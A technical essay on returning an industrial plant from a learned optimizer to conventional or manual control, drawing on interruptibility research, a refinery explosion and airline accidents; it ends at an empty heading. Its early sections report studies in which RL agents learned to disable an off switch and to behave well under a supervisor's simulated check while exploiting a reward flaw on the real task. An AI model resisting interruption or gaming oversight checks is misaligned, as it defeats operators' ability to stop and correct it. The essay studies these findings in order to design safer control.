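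Q-learning: r + γ·max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ·Q(s′, a_next)

Here r is the latest score, γ discounts later scores, s′ is the new state and a_next is the move that actually comes next. Q-learning always uses the best next move in its update, so an operator's choice of a different move makes no difference. Sarsa uses the operator's move, which has a lower score, so it rates the states that lead to overrides lower. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses a next move drawn from its own policy instead of the operator's move.

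The proof has conditions that a plant cannot meet. It requires a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an algorithm that keeps trying every move in every state. Interruptions must also fail sometimes. Under one schedule the proof allows, a requested interruption takes effect with probability 1 − c/√n after n visits to a state. If c is 1, the learner would ignore one request in ten after 100 visits. Operators need overrides that work every time, so engineers should do this kind of learning on a simulator. Once the policy has stopped learning, overrides cannot change it. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible.

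*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests the idea in a small simulated world where an agent can press a button that disables its own interruption. A Q-learning agent has no incentive to press it if the interruption overrides the agent's moves. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that people can interrupt separately, which is closer to the coordinated agents at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant.

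*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) tested four algorithms in a version of the off-switch world. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa that uses its own intended next move left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total score, learned to disable it. In another test, a supervisor simulated the agent's policy before letting it act on the real task. The evolution strategy learned to behave properly in the simulation and exploit a flaw in the reward function on the real task. Good behavior in simulation is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior on the real task if training rewarded the policy for passing the same check.

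Ignoring overrides has a drawback, because the algorithms that left the off switch alone also ignored damage to themselves. In a second test world, they drank whisky that made their later moves erratic, while the other two algorithms avoided it. A plant policy that ignores overrides could similarly fail to learn that a valve often sticks in a certain state.

Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can get the right behavior in both cases by choosing how to record each one in the training data. For an operator's override, the recorded action should be the valve's actual move. For a sticking valve, it should be the move the policy requested, so that the failure appears as part of how the plant behaves. Operators would therefore have to record why they fixed a valve's position.

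Overrides can also show engineers how to improve the optimizer. If operators keep pulling the column back from 98 because they could not recover it there, the optimizer should run it lower. Engineers can read the operators' reasons and make that change themselves. A policy that learned directly from overrides might instead learn to keep the alarms from sounding.

### When to take over the whole unit

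An operator should stop overriding single variables and take control of the whole unit, through conventional control if it is ready, in any of these cases:

- **The free valves cannot keep every variable within its limits.** With u1 fixed in the two-valve example, if y1 and y2 may each deviate by up to 2.5, closing u2 by between 1.88 and 2.5 satisfies both limits. If they may deviate by only 2, no position of u2 does.
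- **Operators have fixed more valves than the policy's training covered.** If testing covered pairs, the third fixed valve should trigger reversion.
- **The operator has to override a second variable to undo the optimizer's response to the first.** More overrides will probably bring more responses to undo.
- **The operator cannot explain what the other valves are doing.** Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, told Chemical Processing that an operator is obliged to turn off a controller in that situation.
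- **The time left is approaching the takeover time.** The operator should start while the display still shows more than the eight minutes that a takeover of the column needs.

Before an override takes effect, software can check the limits, the number of fixed valves and the time left, and warn the operator, but it cannot check whether the operator understands the optimizer's moves.

Some variables are unsuitable for a single-variable override. In the exothermic reactor, the optimizer keeps the tank at 350 K only by adjusting the jacket temperature, so holding that temperature constant is the same as switching the optimizer off. If an operator asks to hold it constant, the control system should switch the reactor to the backup cooling controller.

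## Returning to conventional control before manual operation

When an operator switches off the learned optimizer, a conventional controller, if one is ready, can take over the valves within seconds. This gives the operator time to work out what has happened before taking manual control. Reversion can still go wrong, because the conventional controller may have last run months ago under quite different conditions, and a plant left in standby can become dangerous while everyone believes it is safe.

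### The steps between the optimizer and a trip

The table gives the steps for the invented column. The times are illustrations, and each plant has to work out its own.

| Step | Condition for entering it | Who or what starts it | How long the column may stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimizer | Good readings, familiar state, conventional controller ready | Operator | No fixed limit |
| MPC | Optimizer has stopped or failed a check, and the MPC's model fits the present state | Timer, input check, check for unfamiliar readings, or operator | Weeks |
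| PID loops in automatic | MPC is unavailable or its model does not fit | The same, or the MPC's own fault detection | Days, at an average of 95 |
| Manual valves | A loop has lost its sensor or is pushing the wrong way | Operator, or the loop itself when its reading goes bad | About an hour, with one person doing nothing else |
| Safe hold | Nobody can keep the column within limits, or nobody understands its state | Operator or automatic sequence | Four hours, with a check every hour |
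| Trip | A measurement reaches its trip point, or the hold fails a check | Safety system or operator | Until engineers find the cause and approve a restart |

For a distillation column, the safe hold could be total reflux, in which operators stop the feed and send everything that leaves the top back into the column.

The plant can skip steps. The exothermic reactor at 350 K should go from the optimizer to its backup cooling controller and then to a trip, because an operator with other duties could not control it by hand. A lower step is also not always safer than the one above it. Working the valves by hand requires more of the operator than any other step in the table, so operators of a plant with a good safe hold may prefer to go straight to that hold when the PID loops fail.

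### What should start a reversion

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other government agencies, advises plants to set their own thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. It also advises them to update their existing safety procedures to cover failures of the AI system and ways to bypass it.

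The operator's own switch comes first, and it should work every time without anyone having to give a reason. The other triggers are automatic.

Many plant instruments have a timer that can detect when an optimizer stops sending updates. Yokogawa's *EJX930A User Manual* describes a PID controller that can take its setpoint from a remote computer. If the computer does not renew the setpoint within a preset time, the controller stops using it and switches to an ordinary mode. A Fisher manual on ManualsOnline describes loops that switch to automatic if the computer was sending setpoints and to manual if it was sending valve positions. With those settings, if an optimizer that moves valves directly failed, the operator would have to control them manually, unless engineers had put a conventional controller between the optimizer and the valves.

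The same manual suggests a longer timer to prevent unwanted switches. At a drift of 0.4 a minute, a five-minute timer would let the column variable go from 98 to 100 before triggering a switch. A timer also can't detect bad moves that an optimizer sends on schedule.

Input checks look for readings that are frozen, out of range or inconsistent with their neighbors. They also need to ensure that the fallback controller does not depend on the reading that just failed, a requirement engineers could easily forget. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, discussed below, meets this requirement by restricting its recovery controller to a separate set of fallback measurements.

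Readings can all be valid and still be unlike anything in the training data. Checking each one against its historical range misses odd combinations, so a common test is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how readings normally move together. Take two readings a and b, scaled so that each has an average of 0 and a typical spread of 1, with a correlation of 0.9:

d² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19

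If a and b are both at 1.5, d is about 1.5, which is unremarkable. If a is at 1.5 and b is at −1.5, d is 6.7, although each reading alone is still ordinary. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses this kind of distance in a supervisor that learns when to rely on a reinforcement-learning policy and when to hand over to a fallback.

Somebody has to choose the distance that triggers reversion. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), on electricity networks, describes a way to set the threshold for a similar measure, the policy's own uncertainty. Engineers set aside data that the policy never trained on and pick out the states where it does clearly worse than a reference policy. They then set the threshold so that only a chosen share of those states falls below it. With 200 such states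 and a share of 5%, ten would go undetected. The method is sensible, but it can't show whether the threshold would catch kinds of trouble that are missing from the set-aside data.

Poor results can also trigger a return to conventional control. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, the learned controller gave up control when it had no permitted action, and lost it automatically if it broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount.

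### Reverting too readily

Reverting to conventional control has drawbacks, which is a reason not to trigger it too easily. In *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* (2024), a simulated process scored 1.52 on a normalized cost when it ran only on its fallback controller, against 1.002 with the optimizing controller. Jang and colleagues' fallback was a robust MPC with limits tightened by 15%, and it took over in 11.4% of simulated episodes.

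Timing worries me less than it should, a plant engineer might say, because PID loops have always coped.

Reverting to conventional control at every disturbance may slow the plant's recovery. In a simulation in *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2019), the pressure of the ethylene feed suddenly rose to 120% of normal. An ordinary PID loop had still not settled the pressure in the next vessel after 30 minutes, while a learned policy that adjusted the same loop's setpoint once a minute settled it in a few. The policy had trained on exactly that fault, so the comparison favors it. But if an optimizer does handle upsets better, reverting during one gives the plant a slower controller when speed matters. Triggers should therefore respond to signs that the optimizer has failed or is in conditions it can't handle, not to every disturbance.

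Reversion should also latch, meaning that the plant stays on conventional control until a person switches the optimizer back on. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), a study of balancing a pendulum on a moving cart, warns that badly designed switching can make a system chatter between controllers and wear out its actuators. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* reports that the company running the building's controls had to flip a switch by hand before the AI could resume. Rockwell Automation's *PPID shed settings* offers latching as an option for its PID controllers. Yokogawa's instrument can be set either to return to the remote computer or to stay in its current mode, and engineers should choose to have it stay.

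### Transfer without a jump

A waiting controller that starts from the wrong valve position will disturb the plant the instant it takes over. Most PID loops in process plants use only the first two terms of the PID formula:

valve signal = Kp·e + I

e is the setpoint minus the measurement, and I is the integral term, which changes by Ki·e every minute. Suppose the column's waiting controller has a Kp of 0.5 and a Ki of 0.2, and each point of steam valve opening raises the column variable by 0.8. The controller last ran when the column needed the steam valve at 44%, so I is still 44. The optimizer stops with the valve at 36%, the variable at 99 and the setpoint at 98, so e is −1.

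Without any preparation, the controller calculates 0.5 × (−1) + 44 = 43.5%. The valve jumps open by 7.5 points, which would eventually raise the variable by 6, to 105. The integral term would start to correct the error, but that would take several minutes, and the column would cross its limit first.

Bumpless transfer avoids this by making the waiting controller track the valve. While the optimizer runs, the software keeps resetting the integral term to

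I = actual valve position − Kp·e

which here is 36 + 0.5 = 36.5. At the switch, the controller calculates −0.5 + 36.5 = 36%, and the valve does not move. It then starts to close gently, because the variable is above its setpoint.

Leaving the waiting controller to calculate on its own is worse than freezing it. If its setpoint is the old average of 95 while the optimizer holds 98, its integral term falls by 0.6 a minute. The term would drop from 44 to zero in 73 minutes, and the next switch to conventional control would shut the steam valve.

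Another method is to have every controller calculate a change in valve position and add it to one shared stored value, so nothing needs resetting. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) tested this by switching between PI control and another control law, and found no jump either at steady state or during a transient. To avoid a jump when switching to MPC, it should receive the actual valve positions and the recent moves whose effects have not yet appeared before it takes over.

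### Why a smooth transfer can still fail

A waiting controller that copies only the valve's position can still upset the plant if the valve is moving at the switch. Suppose the optimizer is again cancelling a slow change in the column's feed by closing the steam valve half a point a minute. At the switch, the waiting controller has the right valve position and no error, so it stops closing the valve. The variable then climbs until the error is large enough to make the integral term move at half a point a minute. That takes an error of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, so the variable rises toward 100.5. It passes 100 about 13 minutes after a transfer that looked smooth. Engineers can fix this by having the waiting controller also copy the valve's recent rate of movement.

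A more dangerous failure happens when the controller pushes the wrong way. Suppose a reactor's yield, in percent, depends on its temperature T in degrees:

yield = 100 − 0.01(T − 350)²

The yield curve peaks at 350 degrees. Its slope, which control engineers call the gain, is −0.02(T − 350). The yield is 99.75 at both 345 and 355, but the gain is +0.1 at 345 and −0.1 at 355, so raising the temperature by one degree increases the yield by about 0.1 at 345 and lowers it by about 0.1 at 355.

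Operators have always run this reactor at 345, where engineers tuned a loop to raise the temperature when the yield is too low. The optimizer has moved the reactor to 355. Bumpless transfer prevents a jump when the loop takes over. Then the temperature drifts up by 0.1 and the yield slips slightly, so the loop raises the temperature, which lowers the yield further. If the loop adds one degree a minute for each point the yield is below target, and the process responds at once, the temperature takes 22 minutes to reach 356 and only another 17 to reach 365, where the yield is 97.75. For the first 20 minutes, an operator would have little reason to suspect a problem.

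The loop can also fail this way when it starts on the good side of the peak. If impure feed lowers the whole curve so that the best possible yield is 99.6, a loop with a target of 99.75 will raise the temperature from 345, pass the peak and keep raising it.

An MPC usually has the same weakness, because it predicts with a linear model that engineers fitted to tests near one operating point. With a gain of +0.1, it would predict that raising the temperature from 355 to 357 adds 0.2 to the yield, when it actually lowers the yield by 0.24. A gain can also have the right sign but the wrong size. At 340 the gain is twice what it is at 345, so a loop tuned at 345 would react twice as strongly there and might oscillate. At 348 the same loop would be sluggish.

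*Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that switching to a baseline PID controller keeps a loop stable even if the learned controller was unstable, as long as the baseline is itself stable. The yield loop at 355 is not stable. The remedy is to revert to a controller whose direction does not change, here one that holds the temperature and does not respond to the yield, and to lower the temperature to 345 before turning the yield loop back on.

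According to *Reinforcement Learning based Design of Linear Fixed Structure Controllers* (2020), switching between controllers that each keep a loop stable can still destabilize it. A stable controller may let a deviation grow for a while before shrinking it, and if the plant keeps switching during that growth, the deviation never shrinks. This is another reason to latch the switch to conventional control.

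### Retreat, hand back in place, or hold

When a plant is close to a limit but in conditions operators know, automatic control should move it away from the limit before a person takes over the valves. If the optimizer still works and the handback is planned, the operator can lower the optimizer's target from 98 to 95, wait, and then switch it off. If the optimizer has failed, the conventional controller has to move the plant instead. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that prepares for failure by calculating two plans at every step, a normal one and one that leads to a recovery region. For a plant, that region would be the states operators know. Both plans begin with the same move, so if a monitor detects a fault one step later, the recovery plan is still valid and the controller continues with it.

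If the plant is unstable at its current operating point, it suits the operator to switch to the conventional controller there, without moving the plant first, provided that controller was designed for that exact point. The exothermic reactor at 350 K cannot wait, and moving it to another state would require a working controller anyway. The backup cooling controller should take over the jacket immediately, then bring the reactor down to its cold state.

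Holding means leaving the valves or setpoints where they are. It suits a plant that is stable, well away from its limits and in a state nobody recognizes, because the conventional controller's gains are least trustworthy there and the operator has time to think. The plant can then retreat slowly. Holding is a poor default otherwise. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that repeating the last command is not generally a safe fallback. With the column at 98 and drifting at 0.4 a minute, holding would bring it to its limit in five minutes.

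### Two days in standby at Torrance

A hold can also fail slowly. In February 2015, an explosion wrecked part of ExxonMobil's refinery in Torrance, California, while the unit involved was in a standby mode called Safe Park. The US Chemical Safety Board describes the accident, which did not involve a learned optimizer, in *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017).

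The unit cracks heavy oil into gasoline using hot powdered catalyst, which circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbons and a regenerator full of air. At 12:50 p.m. on February 16, a vibrating machine on the air side triggered an automatic move to Safe Park. Two barriers were then supposed to keep the hydrocarbons and air apart. One was a plug of catalyst on top of a closed valve, and the other was steam, which kept the reactor at a higher pressure than the neighboring distillation column.

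The plug was gone within minutes because six years of abrasive catalyst had eroded the valve, and the catalyst ran through it. The operators had assumed the plug was in place because the valve was closed. They had assumed the steam barrier was in place because the flow was above 2,000 pounds an hour, a minimum that came from a 2012 maintenance plan and that nobody had ever calculated. One operator asked, "Shouldn't it be a lot higher than that?" and was told that the engineers had looked at it.

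On the morning of February 18, steam was escaping from a flange that workers needed to close off. Supervisors had the main steam flow cut from about 20,000 pounds an hour to about 7,500, still well above the supposed minimum. A similar flow had been enough in 2012, but then the catalyst plug had held and the column's pressure had been about half as high. This time a leaking heat exchanger had raised the pressure, and hydrocarbons flowed backwards through the reactor and the eroded valve. They reached an electrostatic precipitator, a dust filter that sparks in normal use, and exploded at 8:48 a.m. Four contract workers sought first aid for injuries they got while fleeing. A large piece of debris landed close to tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

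ExxonMobil had procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park, but none for staying in it. The CSB concluded that verified limits and conditions requiring shutdown could have prevented the explosion. It suggested measuring the barriers directly, using the pressure difference between the reactor and the column and the level of catalyst above the valve.

The refinery had plausible reasons for staying in standby. Restarting from Safe Park is faster than restarting from a full shutdown, and managers believed that shutting down would expose people to greater hazards. Shutdowns do have hazards, but nobody compared them with the hazard of relying on steam alone, even after managers knew that the valve leaked. The unit spent 44 hours in Safe Park, almost all of them without its catalyst plug. CSB did not ask for a time limit, but a rule requiring somebody to recheck both barriers every few hours,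 or shut down, would have forced a comparison of the two hazards.

The refinery's new owner later wrote a Safe Park procedure and, according to CSB's *Status Change Summary*, changed the precipitator's logic so that it switches off when the main air blower stops. CSB (2021) closed its recommendation that ExxonMobil write procedures for every operating mode, including standby, at its U.S. cracking units.

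For the column, this means total reflux needs its own pressure and level limits, direct readings to check them, and the four-hour limit in the table above.

### A model handback for the column

Suppose the optimizer stops while it is holding the column at 98 as the feed changes, with the steam valve at 36% and a minimum of 30%. The procedure uses a feed cut for the retreat because the steam valve has too little travel left to both make the retreat and counter the feed changes. Assume that each 1% cut in feed lowers the variable by 0.6 after two minutes.

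| Minute | Control system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The timer runs out after 10 seconds without a new move and an alarm sounds. The conventional controller takes the steam valve at 36% and keeps closing it by half a point a minute. The feed starts to fall by 1% a minute | Hears the alarm |
| 0–1 | Holds the variable at 98 | Confirms on the screen that the conventional controller is in charge, and leaves the valves alone |
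| 1–5 | From minute 2, lowers the setpoint by 0.6 a minute as the feed cut takes effect | Finds out why the optimizer stopped, compares key readings with a second instrument, and warns the units upstream and downstream |
| 5 | Stops cutting the feed. The variable should be near 96.2 | If it is above 98.2, outside the normal swing of 2, starts total reflux |
| 7 | The variable reaches 95 | Checks the remaining travel on the steam valve |
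| 8 | Steam valve at 32% | Decides whether to stay on conventional control, which is the default, or go to manual because of a failed valve or sensor |
| 8–12 | Steam valve approaches 30% | Cuts the feed further if its composition is still changing |
| 60 | Asks for a review | With the shift supervisor, confirms that the column is steady, or starts total reflux |

The setpoint has to fall in step with the feed. If it stayed at 98, the controller would open the steam valve to push the dropping variable back up.

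By minute 8 the operator has a column at 95, in a state that operators have run for years. If they did nothing, the steam valve would reach its minimum at minute 12, and the variable would not reach 100 until about minute 26. The procedure is weakest in the first two minutes, before the feed cut has any effect, when the conventional controller must keep the variable within 2 of its average, as the optimizer did. A plant should test whether the controller can do this before relying on the procedure.

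The optimizer should not restart until engineers know why it stopped. When it restarts, it should take over at 95 and move up slowly. *Robust Model Predictive Control for nonlinear discrete-time systems* found that switching from fallback to optimized control could be quite abrupt, because the new optimum may be far from where the fallback left the plant.

The procedure also means that the column can stay at 98 only while the conventional controller is ready to take over. If that controller loses a sensor or someone takes it out of service, the column's readings will look the same, but the only fallback will be an operator who needs eight minutes. The optimizer's setpoint should then drop to 96.8 until the controller is back.

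## Avoiding surprise and mode confusion: lessons from aviation

After a reversion, every valve can be in the right position while the operator is wrong about which controller is running. Pilots have had this problem since autopilots became complicated. Investigators usually recover the flight recorders, so there are second-by-second accounts of how the confusion develops.

In *Automation surprises*, Sarter, Woods and Billings (1997) use the title phrase for moments when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they were counting on. By then, the crew has usually been mistaken for some time about what the automation is set to do, and acting on that mistaken belief is called mode confusion.

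### An engine failure that the autopilot concealed

On February 19, 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet towards Los Angeles when its outer right engine failed to speed up with the other three. A minute and a half later it went out completely. The uneven thrust pushed the plane to the right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel to the left. It could not use the rudder, which is the normal remedy, and it could turn the wheel only about 23 degrees. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives these recorder readings:

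| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | At the limit | Level |
| 10:14:33 | At the limit | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, autopilot switched off | 64° right |

For more than a minute after the engine failed, the plane's bank and heading looked close to normal. The autopilot had turned the captain's control wheel as far as it could, but his hands were not on the wheel and he did not regularly scan it. He was watching the falling airspeed. He switched off the autopilot only so he could push the nose down faster, and took over a plane that was already rolling onto its back. It fell 10,000 feet in the next 33 seconds. The crew regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the plane came out of cloud, and two people were seriously injured.

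During the fall, the captain compared his attitude indicator with the other two in the cockpit. All three agreed, but the first officer concluded that both pilots' indicators had failed. The NTSB found no evidence of a failure and thought the pilots were too disoriented to believe their indicators. An operator who takes over a plant in a strange state could easily dismiss correct readings in the same way.

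The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine as the cause. It named his reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, because the autopilot "effectively masked the approaching onset of the loss of control". The engine failure was manageable. The same engine had lost thrust at high altitude on two flights in the previous four days, and both crews had restarted it at a lower altitude.

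### Alarms on how hard the optimizer is working

Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can hide a developing fault applies to slow faults in a plant. Suppose deposits build up in the column's condenser, and each day's fouling would raise the column variable by 0.8 if nothing else changed. The optimizer offsets this by closing the steam valve one percentage point a day, from 44% towards its minimum of 30%, so the variable stays at 98 for 14 days.

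As the column fouls, the optimizer becomes less able to deal with other disturbances. When the column was clean and a feed change pushed the variable up by 0.4 a minute, the optimizer could close the steam valve by half a point a minute for 28 minutes. After a week of fouling it can do so for 14 minutes. After two weeks it can't do so at all, and the same feed change would bring the variable to its limit in five minutes.

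A leak can stay hidden in the same way. If 100 tonnes an hour enter a vessel and 3 escape, the level controller reduces the outflow to 97, and the level stays constant. Only the difference between the two flows reveals the leak, and flow meters can easily disagree by a percent or two even without one.

Conventional loops hide faults too, but an operator who knows that the steam valve normally sits near 44% may wonder why it is at 35%. A learned optimizer can spread the correction over several valves, so that none of them looks odd. An alarm therefore has to look at all the valves together. One way is to predict where each valve should be for the present feed, weather and targets, and add up the squared differences:

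D = Σ ((uᵢ − ûᵢ) / σᵢ)²

Here uᵢ is the position of valve i, ûᵢ is its predicted position and σᵢ is the usual size of the difference between them. Suppose each of 13 valves differs from its prediction by 1.5 times the usual amount. Any one valve would be that far off about 13% of the time, which is not alarming by itself. But D is 29, and if the valves varied independently it would be that high less than 1% of the time. Valves that an optimizer moves together do not vary independently, so a real alarm needs the Mahalanobis distance instead.

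Engineers have to fit the predictions to records from clean equipment, because a model refit every month would learn to treat fouling as normal. Those records should probably come from the optimizer's early months, not from when operators ran the plant, or the alarm will go off whenever the optimizer improves on what the operators did.

A simpler alarm on remaining valve travel is also worth having. On the China Airlines flight, an alarm at 15 degrees of wheel, about two-thirds of the autopilot's range, would have sounded by 10:13:10, at least half a minute before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain took over.

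But people do not always act on such signs. The NTSB described two DC-10 landings, in 1982 and 1984, in which the crews kept using automatic speed control even though it was holding speeds well above those they had set. The alarm should therefore come with a fixed action, such as lowering the column's setpoint from 98 to 95. Each point of steam moves the column by 0.8, so this change takes 3.75 points of valve travel. The alarm therefore has to sound by day 10, when the valve is at 34%, and preferably several days earlier.

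### A change of control law that the crew did not absorb

On June 1, 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris with 228 people on board. The captain was resting and two copilots were flying. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and at 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected because the computers' speed readings no longer agreed.

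The A330's computers also changed control laws at almost the same moment, which was less obvious. A control law is the rule the computers use to turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under the normal law, the plane cannot stall (lose lift because its wings meet the air at too steep an angle) even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Without reliable airspeed, the computers switched to an alternate law, under which the plane can stall.

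The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds at the start of the emergency. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within about ten seconds, and the plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds from 2:10:51. According to BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, neither copilot ever mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, and seconds later the plane was falling at 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, killing everyone on board.

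The other copilot read out the change of law within 20 seconds, but it was one item in a quickly changing list. BEA thought the copilot who was flying might not have grasped what the change implied, and might have shared the common belief that this aircraft could not stall. A separate altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning. The messages listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but none gave the cause, although the computers had already rejected the speed readings.

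Two design details made matters worse. The flight directors, which are bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, vanished and then came back by themselves in a different mode, aiming for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, but the autopilot stayed off until someone switched it on again. BEA thought the copilot might have been following the bars. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers then treated the angle readings as invalid. So when the copilot lowered the nose, the warning started again, and at least twice he responded by pulling up, which stopped it.

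### Announcing a step down the ladder

A column that drops from MPC to PID loops loses a protection in much the same way. Only the MPC enforces the limit of 100, so an operator who moves a PID loop's setpoint to 99.5 and trusts the controller to stay within the limit is relying on a protection that is no longer active.

A mode change should be announced in one message that gives both the cause and the consequence. The crew of Flight 447 had announcements, but none that did this. For the column, the message might read "Steam on PID. Top temperature lost. Limit of 100 not enforced." If a reversion changes 13 loops at once, the operator should get one such message, not 13, and software should hold back routine alarms that follow from the same event. A permanent mark beside the valve should also show the change to anyone who arrives later, as the captain of Flight 447 did.

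The other two faults can also occur in a plant. When a reversion latches, any on-screen advice should stay off too. An alarm should never clear because its instrument has stopped giving a valid reading. A level alarm that goes quiet when the transmitter fails falsely reassures the operator, as the stall warning did when it stopped.

### Startle and surprise

BEA attributed the violence of the copilot's first movements partly to startle, the brief reflex after a sudden shock. Surprise, which arises when events do not fit what a person expected, lasts longer. It continues until the person finds an explanation that fits, which this crew never did.

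Other crews had reacted similarly. In earlier cases where crews lost their speed readings in cruise, BEA found that almost everyone who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant, and that crews generally did not use the emergency maneuver for unreliable airspeed. The three pilots' training had not prepared them well. They had practiced stalls at about 10,000 feet, knowing that a stall was coming and how to respond. All three had practiced losing airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous 15 months, but the exercise produced none of the many messages that appeared in the real cockpit.

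Experiments in flight simulators support BEA's point. Stephen Casner and colleagues in 2013, and Annemarie Landman and colleagues in 2017, found that airline pilots handled emergencies they had trained for worse when these came without notice than when they were expecting similar ones. Practice that always follows the same script probably overstates how well people will cope.

Startle should matter less on a slow column than in a cockpit, because it passes in seconds and the operator has minutes. Surprise is the larger problem, because it affects the operator during the four minutes spent working out the plant's state, and a wrong explanation can easily use up the rest of the eight minutes.

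The best first response on Flight 447 would have been to do very little. In the alternate law the plane practically holds level flight without any fore-and-aft input, and in the earlier cases BEA reviewed, the crews had not strayed far from their paths. On the China Airlines flight, leaving things alone was the mistake, because the autopilot had reached the limit of its control. An operator cannot tell which situation he is in from the controlled variable, which may look equally steady in both. He needs to see how much correction the automation was applying just before it stopped.

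### A throttle that was on but not holding speed

On July 6, 2013, Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777 with 307 people on board, was approaching San Francisco too high. According to NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot selected an autopilot mode that he expected to bring the plane down faster. Because the plane was below the altitude set in the system, the mode started a climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which normally controls speed through engine thrust, into a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed.

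UPI's *NTSB* (2013) reported that the change happened at about 1,600 feet, and that the pilot believed the autothrottle was "always working". By 500 feet the plane had slowed to 137 knots, the correct landing speed, but it kept slowing because the engines were still at idle. According to NTSB's *Operational Factors*, the instructor pilot called out "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots and added power, but too late to climb away. The plane hit a seawall, and three passengers died.

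The crew nearly fixed the problem by accident. They switched off both flight directors, but never at the same time. With the autopilot off, switching them off together would have returned the autothrottle to holding speed.

The pilot was not the only person who misunderstood HOLD. In other modes the autothrottle engages by itself if the speed falls too low, but in HOLD it does not. The head of training at a large 777 operator told investigators he did not think this was widely known, FlightGlobal reported. A test pilot at the US aviation regulator, flying a 787 with a similar system, had not understood it either. According to KQED, Asiana accepted that its crew should have monitored the speed but also blamed the design, which American and European regulators had warned Boeing about. Boeing pointed to the pilots' actions and their departures from procedure, AIN (2014) reported. The NTSB included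 the crew's errors in the probable cause and listed the system's complexity as a contributing factor.

That dispute reflects a wider disagreement about how to study automation surprise. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts a view that measures each person's thinking against a norm with one that looks at how people and machines make sense of a situation together. The first view leads to more training and stricter monitoring, while the second leads to changes in the displays and modes. For a plant, the second seems the better place to start, because another training course will probably not fix a mode that a test pilot cannot follow.

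### Confirming who holds each valve

The plant counterpart is an operator who thinks a loop is in automatic when it isn't, for example because someone put the steam loop in manual to help a colleague in the field and then forgot it. A closer match to HOLD is a loop that is correctly labeled as automatic although nothing is controlling the variable, either because the optimizer that supplies its setpoint has stopped or because its valve is already at its limit.

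An alarm on the variable comes late in such cases. If the column starts at 98 and drifts by 0.4 a minute, an alarm at 99 comes two and a half minutes before the limit of 100. The column takes two minutes to respond, so the operator has 30 seconds to find the loop and fix it. An alarm on the mode change would give the operator three minutes. Asiana's crew depended on the late kind of sign, and NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) reports that the plane's low-speed alert was designed for cruise, not landing. A plant has the same problem when an optimizer moves to a new operating point and the alarm settings stay the same.

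Besides the mode, the screen should therefore show what is moving each valve, what it is aiming at and whether it can still move:

| Valve | Moved by | Aim | Can it move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Conventional controller | Column variable at 98 | Yes, 6 points left |
| Feed | Nobody, in manual | None | Only by hand |
| Reflux | PID loop | Setpoint from the optimizer, 12 minutes old | Yes, but the setpoint is stale |

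At a takeover, two people can read these lines to each other, one naming each valve and the other saying who or what controls it. At five seconds per valve, this takes about a minute for a unit with 13 valves. That is an eighth of the column's takeover time, but it replaces part of the four minutes spent working out what is going on.

Procedures like this fail when people are busy. Asiana already required its pilots to call out mode changes, but the pilot did not call out this one, and the instructor was probably occupied with the flaps. A read-back works best when nothing else is happening, such as at a shift change or a planned handback. During an upset, operators have to rely mainly on the screen to see which mode the plant is in.

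### How far the comparison goes

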